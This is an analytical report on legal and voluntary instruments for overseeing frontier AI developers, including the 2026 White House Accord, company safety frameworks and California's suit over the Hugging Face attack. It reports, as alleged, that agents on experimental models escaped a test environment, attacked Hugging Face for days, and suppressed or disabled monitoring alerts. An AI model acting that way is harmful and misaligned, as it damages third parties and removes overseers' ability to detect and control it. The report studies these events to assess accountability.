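# Binding and non-binding instruments in government oversight of frontier AI developers

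## What makes a promise to a government binding

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments oversee these companies through both binding and non-binding instruments. Binding instruments are laws, orders or agreements whose breach allows a court or public authority to impose a legal consequence. Non-binding instruments are promises or standards whose breach has no legal consequence by itself. A company can be subject to both at once. In late 2026, for example, a developer might have duties under SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, and also have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 and that no court will enforce.

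The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. By November 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, does similar testing and research. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. US state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can take companies to court under state law, and California's has also negotiated an agreement with OpenAI.

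The word "binding" combines four questions that can have different answers. Suppose a developer promises that an outside evaluator will test each model before release. Does the developer have a legal duty to keep the promise? How precise is the promise? Who checks whether the developer keeps it? What happens if the developer breaks it? News reports tend to sort instruments into "binding" and "voluntary", which is adequate for a headline but doesn't separate these questions.

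### Four questions about one promise

States sign many documents that no court will ever enforce, and scholars of international law have long puzzled over why some of them matter a great deal. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits an agreement's legal character into three parts. Obligation is whether a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies what they must do. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized third parties to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. An agreement can easily rate higher on one than on another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Cold War Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not legally binding. The Vienna ozone convention of 1985 was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments were worded generally, or even as exhortations.

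Abbott and colleagues treat obligation, precision and delegation as matters of degree. Their scale for obligation runs from an unconditional duty, through exhortation, to an explicit denial of any intent to create a legal duty. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, accepts that an agreement's content and monitoring can vary by degree, but holds that the agreement itself is either law or not. For companies, Raustiala's view seems the better place to start, because a judge who hears a case against a developer has to decide whether the developer owed a duty and cannot rule that it partly did.

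An obligation that seems only partly binding is usually fully binding but loosely worded. The IMF's articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, which Abbott and colleagues class as a weak obligation at best. Yet Raustiala points out that arbitrators have had to decide what "best efforts" required under an air services agreement between the United States and Britain. A law requiring developers to make reasonable efforts to have their models tested would still be binding, and its weakness would be its imprecise wording.

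The sample promise is imprecise. "Outside" might cover a firm that the developer chooses and pays. "Each model" might or might not include an updated version of a model already on sale. "Release" might mean sale to the public or first use by the company's own engineers. The promise also doesn't specify how long the test lasts or what the evaluator looks for.

A vague rule can still be binding if a strong court interprets it. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to work out what that means. Abbott and colleagues count many such arrangements as virtually equal to the hardest kind of law. Without a court or agency to interpret a vague rule, that job falls mostly to the actors it governs. A developer that had only pledged to have its models tested, for example, would decide for itself what counts as a release.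 Raustiala leaves precision out of his framework partly because its importance depends on who does the reviewing. Outsiders also need to see the text. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (September 2026) that the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalized in August, so the public could not judge whether its terms were precise.

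Abbott and colleagues' scheme puts both checking and consequences under "delegation". For AI they are worth separating, because governments have set up testers that can examine a model but cannot act on what they find. The value of such a tester depends on its independence, its funding and whether it publishes. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI were the outside evaluator in the sample promise, the public might learn little more than that a test took place.

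A breach may have legal consequences, such as a fine, damages or a court order, or other consequences, such as bad press, lost customers or a senator proposing new legislation. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition because defining law by its effects would make it impossible to ask whether law has any effects.

The four questions do not cover how much a promise requires. Raustiala treats this separately, as the substance of an agreement, and notes that some agreements require major policy changes while others formalize what states already do. One of his examples is the 2002 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which made binding the reductions that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. Likewise, a binding, precise and well-policed testing law could change nothing if every developer already had its models tested.

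### The instruments and their look-alikes

A voluntary commitment is a non-binding promise that a company makes to or with a government, usually alongside other companies. A unilateral assurance is a promise that one party publishes on its own, without asking for anything in return, and can change alone. The two are easy to confuse because neither has legal force and their wording may be identical. But a government has received the voluntary commitment and can complain if the company breaks it. A developer's safety framework, its published plan for finding dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them, is a unilateral assurance unless a law or agreement makes it more than that.

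Review is an outside check, by someone with no power to order anything, of whether a company kept its promise or whether a system is safe. Approval power is the legal authority to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model until it meets certain conditions. In both cases, experts may get access to an unreleased model and write up what they find. If the findings are bad, an approver can hold the model back, but a reviewer can only report them. Abbott and colleagues observe that states almost never give judicial or quasi-judicial authority to a third party under rules that lack legal force. If this pattern holds for AI, approval power should appear in statutes and perhaps in enforceable agreements, and voluntary commitments should include review at most.

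An enforceable agreement is a document negotiated between a government and a company that the government can have enforced. Voluntary commitments can also be signed, so readers may confuse the two. The title is little help in telling them apart, because a "memorandum of understanding" may create legal duties or disclaim them. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties intended a legal duty and whether it meets the law's requirements for a contract, a settlement or a court order. Treaty law has the same difficulty. Raustiala cites a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain in which the International Court of Justice held that exchanges of notes amounted to a treaty, though he considers such cases highly unusual.

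The wording of a promise can be evidence of whether the parties intended it to bind. According to US State Department guidance cited by Abbott and colleagues, very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intent not to create legal obligations. Precision is a separate question from whether a duty exists, but it can help answer that question. Defining "release" would therefore help drafters who want the testing promise to bind.

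A company's duty under an enforceable agreement comes from its consent, so the agreement binds only the companies that entered it, and they can bargain over its terms. A statute applies to all companies that meet its criteria, even if they lobbied against it.

Finally, a mixed arrangement joins binding and non-binding parts, such as a legal duty to report on a voluntary target. The binding part may be strict. For example, a developer that is free to skip outside testing might still face a heavy fine for lying about whether it had any. A weak law, which is easily confused with a mixed arrangement, puts the whole subject under a duty but has loose wording or feeble penalties.

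Much of the literature calls the middle of this range "soft law", but the term causes more confusion than it resolves. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) acknowledges that scholars have not reached consensus about it. Raustiala collects examples of its use for both promises without legal force and clauses in binding treaties that only urge action, so calling an instrument "soft law" leaves unclear whether it creates a legal duty.

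### The same sentence in four documents

Abbott and colleagues stress that a declaration without legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute. They give the example of the World Bank, which issues detailed policies on matters such as environmental impact assessment. Those policies become legally binding, without any change in wording, when the Bank writes them into a loan agreement.

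The testing promise can likewise appear in different documents. Its wording is assumed to be the same in every row of the table: "an outside evaluator will test each model before release".

| Where the promise appears | Who can check it | Who can change it | Who can sue over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge signed with a government (voluntary commitment) | Anyone the developer lets in; the government can ask but cannot insist | The signatories together, though any company can walk away | Nobody, over the pledge itself |
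| The developer's own policy (unilateral assurance) | The developer, and any outsider it invites | The developer alone, at any time | Nobody, over the policy itself |
| A term of an enforceable agreement | The government party, with whatever access the agreement gives it | Both parties together, with a court's consent if the term is part of a court order | The government party; outsiders rarely |
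| A statutory duty | The agency or official with powers under the statute | The legislature, or an agency with power to make rules | The public authority responsible for enforcement; private people only where the law gives them that right |

Deception law is the consumer and competition law that penalises misleading public statements by businesses. It can apply to a company that advertised testing it never did, even if the company's promise to the government was not binding. But the lawsuit would be about the misleading statement, and the remedy need not require the company to do the testing.

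A negotiated agreement can go further than a short statute in some respects, such as by giving officials access to internal records and unreleased models. But a new attorney general may agree to loosen an agreement without much publicity, while repealing a statute takes a vote.

### Two hard cases

Writers disagree about whether the testing promise would be binding if a legislature enacted it as a duty but attached no penalty. Raustiala would call it law. He notes that many rules of constitutional law have little prospect of enforcement by judges, yet lawyers do not call those rules soft. He also cites writers on the other side. R. R. Baxter classed unenforceable commitments as soft law, and Carlos Nino held that a rule is valid only if states and international bodies are willing to enforce it.

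An instrument is binding, as defined at the start, only if breaching it has a legal consequence, which need not be a penalty. A developer's duty to commission a test is binding if a court can order the developer to commission it, or can merely declare that the developer broke the law. Even a statutory duty is not binding if nobody may bring a case and no authority may act. This result is awkward, and a legal theorist might well reject it, but it suits oversight, where an official mainly wants to know what she can do after a breach.

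A duty can also be legally binding before a regulator has the power to fine anyone for breaching it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied duties to providers of new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could fine them only from 2 August 2026.

Breaking a promise can have serious consequences even if the promise has no legal force. The Basel Committee, which writes capital standards for banks, states that its conclusions "do not, and were never intended to, have legal force", but countries have implemented its standards anyway. The diamond trade is an example closer to private companies. Lisa Bernstein, whom Raustiala quotes, found that the industry had systematically rejected state-made law in favour of its own rules, institutions and sanctions. A dealer who loses his standing in such a trade may lose more than any court would have made him pay.

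Guzman argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that features that make an agreement more credible do so by increasing the loss from a violation. The parties therefore have to balance better compliance against the larger loss if a violation happens anyway. On this view, a pledge whose breach would cost a developer a billion dollars in lost business looks more binding than a statute with a small capped fine.

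The threat of losing customers may well deter a developer from breaking a public pledge more effectively than a legal penalty would, but it does not make the pledge binding. That depends on who imposes the consequences and on what authority. Customers were free to leave before the developer promised anything, and they remain free to ignore a breach. The government that received the pledge can neither make them leave nor compel the developer to run a test it promised but skipped. If the government instead cancels a contract because the developer skipped testing that the contract required, the binding instrument is the contract term, whatever the developer also pledged in public. The non-legal consequences of breaking a pledge are real, but they depend on other people still caring when the breach comes to light, so a developer with a popular product and a friendly administration might face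 none.

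## Commitments that companies sign with governments

A government that wants frontier developers to act quickly can write a list of commitments and ask their executives to sign it, without a vote by the legislature. The White House did this in July 2023 and September 2026, and Britain and South Korea did it in May 2024. All three texts are voluntary, but some of their promises would be much easier for an outsider to check than others.

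### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

In July 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nine more joined later. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the companies promised to test their systems' security internally and externally, make progress on sharing information, develop technology for detecting AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems could do. They intended these promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. FedScoop describes the commitments as largely future-oriented and lacking explicit rules. They also have no deadlines, so it is hard to say when a company has failed to keep one.

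In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. The group was more international than the White House one and included Mistral of France, Samsung, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Seoul text had no more legal force than the White House one, but part of it was easy to check. In February 2025 anyone could see whether a company had published a framework, though not whether it would stop at its own threshold.

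After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments whether they would stick to them. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Voluntary commitments are vulnerable to a change of government because the new government may not want them. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, said the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough and so followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

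### What the companies signed in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology executives, and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is only the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document has one page of text and one of signatures, and that Trump published it on Truth Social, his social media site.

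The Accord's signatories were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train their models. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir also attended the gathering. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had all joined the 2023 commitments, but none of them signed the Accord.

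Most of the text is a list of four "layers of controls and audits". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* reproduces the list.

**Internal controls.** Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) in training and after deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording follows a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mascellino notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

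A team inside the company should make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.

The company should also have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls work as intended. This assessment does not cover whether the model is safe, so a developer with weak controls that worked exactly as designed could get a clean report.

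The Accord's audit layer covers independent assessments, which a visiting firm could carry out once a year. Its wording doesn't support Sanger's claim that the Accord goes beyond the 2023 pledge in one respect, by letting outside experts work alongside the companies' developers and raise the alarm about problems. Such embedded evaluators were part of a proposal Amodei had published earlier in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had committed to them in reply, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

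An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and should ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. None of the four layers provides for reporting those problems to anyone beyond the directors.

The strength of these commitments is open to dispute. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, says that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove them false. The companies use "will" only when they say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

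That reading is a little harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also quotes the signatories calling the controls and audits critical "regardless of whether this is required" and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". So they did promise to implement the layers, but not by any date or to any standard.

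The text also states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It doesn't specify who would decide this or what would prompt the decision. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that the signatories did not support legislating immediately. The 2023 signatories had treated their promises as a stopgap until there was regulation, whereas the 2026 signatories left open whether there should be any.

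### The December deadlines

The Accord got its first dates on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies. CNA (2026) reported the White House's statement on the meeting. As of early December, the items below were all still due.

| Layer | What is due | Date | The White House's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for implementing them | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
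| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Internal checking team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Board committee | Meet to review the company's compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" |

These dates make the Accord more precise. After 31 December, for example, a reporter can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have missed a deadline it agreed to.

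The sequence is odd, though, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. The commitment to a board committee is also the weakest, even though every report under the Accord is supposed to go to that committee. The companies only aim for the committee to meet by the end of January, so a company that misses that date will not have broken a promise. Each company's own directors are responsible for reviewing whether it complies with the Accord.

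At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring, it will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The group first met in the last week of October. Its task includes considering whether AI companies can be held to account under existing liability laws, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

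If the deadline is counted from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the second set of Accord deadlines. The Force could use the report to record which companies met those deadlines. It is unclear whether it will, because the report's announced subject is much broader and the Force's role is to coordinate policy and write the report, not to regulate companies.

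### What the Accord leaves out

The developer has no legal duty under the agreement, which answers the first of the four questions. When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding in any way, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding." National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says the agreement lacks a federal regulatory requirement, penalties, an agency to supervise compliance, and a government certification process.

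The text is also imprecise. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted in Nautilus, noted that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure either. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of generative AI, pointed out that it includes nothing about slowing development, which several of the companies' leaders had endorsed two weeks earlier.

The company's own staff, its directors, and an auditor it picks check its compliance, without a government reviewer. CAISI tests models under a separate arrangement.

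The companies also do not have to publish anything, including the auditor's report or a summary of it. This omission seems the hardest to excuse, because publication needs no statute and other voluntary texts include it. The 2023 commitments covered public reporting on systems' capabilities. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined Canada, France and several other governments in the non-binding "Paris call for AI safety and security". The signatories said they would work on a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, in a standard format for comparing models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies also committed to allowing some independent testing and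 to shutting down systems when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed the call.

There is no standard for auditors either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories never defined who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. In one of her examples, a firm helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. An evaluator could also agree to exclude the major risks from its scope, and customers might mistake the result for an endorsement of the whole system. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation.

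The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring her firm business and keep out some of its competitors, which is a reason to be careful with her remedies, especially accreditation. But National Law Review also found the gap she describes, noting that the text neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for what they must test.

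The Accord sets no consequences for a company that breaches it. A breach might still strengthen the case for legislation in Congress, where members are already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that contains many of the same principles.

The Accord probably requires little of the leading developers. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had committed to them. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had already promised independent evaluators. The Accord may require more of signatories that had promised less, which could become clear at the December dates.

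### The case for self-policing and the objections

Trump argues that the companies understand both their models and their responsibility. He told reporters that "these models are very complex" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, though beside Trump he described it as "a start".

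Amodei was less enthusiastic, saying that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Earlier that month he had argued for regulating every American frontier developer, with mandatory transparency and third-party audits, so his signature is poor evidence that he thinks the Accord is enough.

*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly complained that AI firms can define safety on their own terms. National Law Review sets out the reply that developers have technical knowledge that regulators lack, and that if a regulator prescribed every safeguard, its rules would soon be obsolete. This is a good argument for letting developers design their own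 controls, but a much weaker one for letting them choose their auditor without any criteria and keep the results private, because new models don't make a rule on conflicts of interest obsolete.

Sanger raises a related objection, that drug companies cannot approve their own medicines and Boeing cannot certify its own planes. Defenders of the Accord can answer that banks and public companies routinely rely on independent auditors, as its signatories have promised to do. But American public companies are audited because securities law requires it, and rules limit who may act as auditor. The comparison therefore supports making the Accord law more than keeping it voluntary.

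Sanger also asks why a form of agreement that seemed plausible in 2023 should be sufficient in 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Buchanan thinks it is even clearer now that the federal government will need to act, though he has consulted for Anthropic and other firms and was about to publish a book on the subject. The best defence of the Accord is that it was a real change for this administration. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate models, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Trump had dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as "a hoax". His position changed a lot, but the new one was roughly where the 2023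 signatories had started.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. By contrast, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) that the Accord is "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation. He likes its flexibility and the companies' freedom to choose their auditors, but he doubts that it will last and thinks the government's role is unclear. A week later, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), he warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. On that view, an agency that collected every unfavourable audit would have another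 way to pressure companies over their models' output. The worry is reasonable, but a statute could limit how the agency uses the audits, whereas the Accord has no rules on how officials may pressure a signatory.

Crowell & Moring warn that the companies' promise to meet regularly may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The Accord becomes more useful for safety as competitors agree on more detailed standards, but it may also look more like collusion.

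Critics most often object that nobody can enforce these commitments. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, said that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The administration replies that companies are already subject to the law. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect these problems, and both Trump and Ferguson have said that they will enforce existing laws strictly. In The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, safety advocates answer that such laws apply only after the damage is done. For example, the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, and a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over it on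 the day of the signing.

Sacks's reply is also a better defence of not legislating than of the Accord, because existing laws apply equally to companies that never signed. Londoño, by contrast, suggests that the FTC could punish a company for breaking the promises it made in the Accord. Under deception law, that would be fairly easy if a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, but much harder if the dispute were over whether its controls were "robust".

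## Companies' own safety promises and the law of deception

Most of the companies that signed the Accord had already made more detailed promises in safety frameworks, which they wrote themselves and can change on their own. But if what a company tells the public about how it handles dangerous models turns out to be false, deception law can apply, even if the company had no duty to say anything. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI partly on that ground.

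### What developers promise in their frameworks

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed within a year. The promises in all three are conditional. Each company describes capabilities that could make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has one of these capabilities, the company promises to put certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying the model further.

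OpenAI's April 2025 version has two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so OpenAI also promises safeguards during development. Those earlier safeguards matter because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's experimental models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Google DeepMind links its "critical capability levels" to security against model theft and a risk review before release.

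All three companies left themselves room to do less if a competitor did less. In its October 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. When OpenAI announced its April 2025 version, it said that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, tell the public about the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

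The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest. Under it, the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company did not specify how many organizations would have to decline to adopt similar protocols, or for how long, before it could drop one of its own.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible, because one company's restraint prevents little harm if a rival has already released a model that can help people make weapons. But the company that decides whether the condition has been met has a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to police, because an outsider would at least know when the company had used it.

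The companies can also rewrite the frameworks. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. These steps make a hasty change harder, but they give no say to customers, regulators or people living near its data centres.

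### Anthropic's pause pledge

When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it said the policy would require it to pause training more powerful models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to keep them safe. This pledge greatly helped the company's reputation, partly because keeping it could have been very expensive.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would hold back a model it considered dangerous only if the company had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and regular Risk Reports on its models. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

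Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests were too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, might also, it said, be beyond any single company.

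Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft and told *Time* magazine that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to stop only when stopping would do the company little harm gives outsiders little to rely on, especially if the company decides for itself whether it is ahead.

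The 2024 version had already dealt with Anthropic's fair point about competitors. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if Anthropic found that another developer was creating a serious risk for the world, and Anthropic had to admit that it was lowering them. Version 3.0 seems to let Anthropic lower them if it is not far enough ahead. The Risk Reports are an improvement, since outsiders can read and criticise them. But they are a poor substitute for a promise to stop, because a company can accurately report a risk and still take it.

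The change required no vote and broke no law. Anthropic announced it openly, so it did not mislead anyone about what it would do from then on. Deception law applies when a company's actions differ from its statements, and a company can remove that difference by changing its statements.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each also promised to admit the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed. An embedded evaluator might see a training run go wrong, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees the records the company has kept.

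California's account of the Hugging Face attack is a good argument for embedding. The state alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks. Someone whose only job was to look for them might have noticed them if OpenAI had given her access to experimental models and logs of their activity. But without the power to end the test, she could only have warned the engineers and perhaps the public.

Neither the Accord nor its December timetable covers embedding, so both pledges remain unilateral assurances. Each company can choose which evaluators to admit, limit what they see and end the arrangement. Readers can check whether either company has kept its word by looking for the evaluator's name and the terms of access, including whether the evaluator may publish without permission.

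### When a statement becomes deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

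A broken promise doesn't fit this test as neatly as a false statement of fact does. A company that sincerely promised to test every model and later failed to do so has not necessarily deceived anyone. The case for deception is stronger if the company never meant to keep the promise, or if it kept advertising the practice after abandoning it. The FTC has long dealt with this problem in privacy policies, many of which no federal law required. In 2014, for example, it charged that Snapchat had told users their messages would disappear when recipients had simple ways to keep them. Snapchat settled. Any claim it made about how long messages lasted had to be true, even though it didn't have to make one.

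The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped it from recovering consumers' money through its main route to court. It can still get an order against the company, which faces large penalties if it breaches that order.

California's Unfair Competition Law is broader, covering "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three. To show that a practice is "fraudulent", the state must prove that members of the public are likely to be deceived, but not that the company knew its statement was false or that anybody relied on it. The "unlawful" part lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other laws. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, a condition that voters added in 2004, but the attorney general doesn't have to meet it and can also seek civil penalties.

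Some statements are too vague to count under either law. The FTC's policy statement excludes obvious exaggeration and "puffing", boasts that no sensible buyer takes as fact. California courts similarly distinguish general praise from specific claims that evidence could disprove. A developer's statement that "we take safety seriously" would almost certainly be too vague to count, while "a person reviews every alert from our test environments" would be specific enough.

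A safety framework describes how a company behaves and doesn't look much like an advertisement, so it is also unclear whether it counts as commercial speech. The best precedent in California is Kasky v. Nike. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike in 1998 over press releases and letters defending the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that these statements were part of a public debate and so had the full protection of the First Amendment. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that a company's factual claims about its own operations can be commercial speech when it makes them to buyers to protect its sales, and that the law may punish such speech if it is misleading. Nike settled the following year, before any court decided whether its claims were false. By the same reasoning, a developer's description of how it tests its models could come under the Unfair Competition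 Law, at least where the company uses it to reassure customers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The claims described below are the state's, and no court has ruled on any of them.

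The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but the state claims the company deliberately left them off or removed them in training and experiments. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

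The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had told the public about this kind of work. The state alleges that OpenAI gave assurances of these kinds:

- it conducted experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- it tested them in "sandboxes", isolated environments strong enough to stop a model from getting out and doing damage

California Attorney General Rob Bonta says these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's later disclosure, in October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

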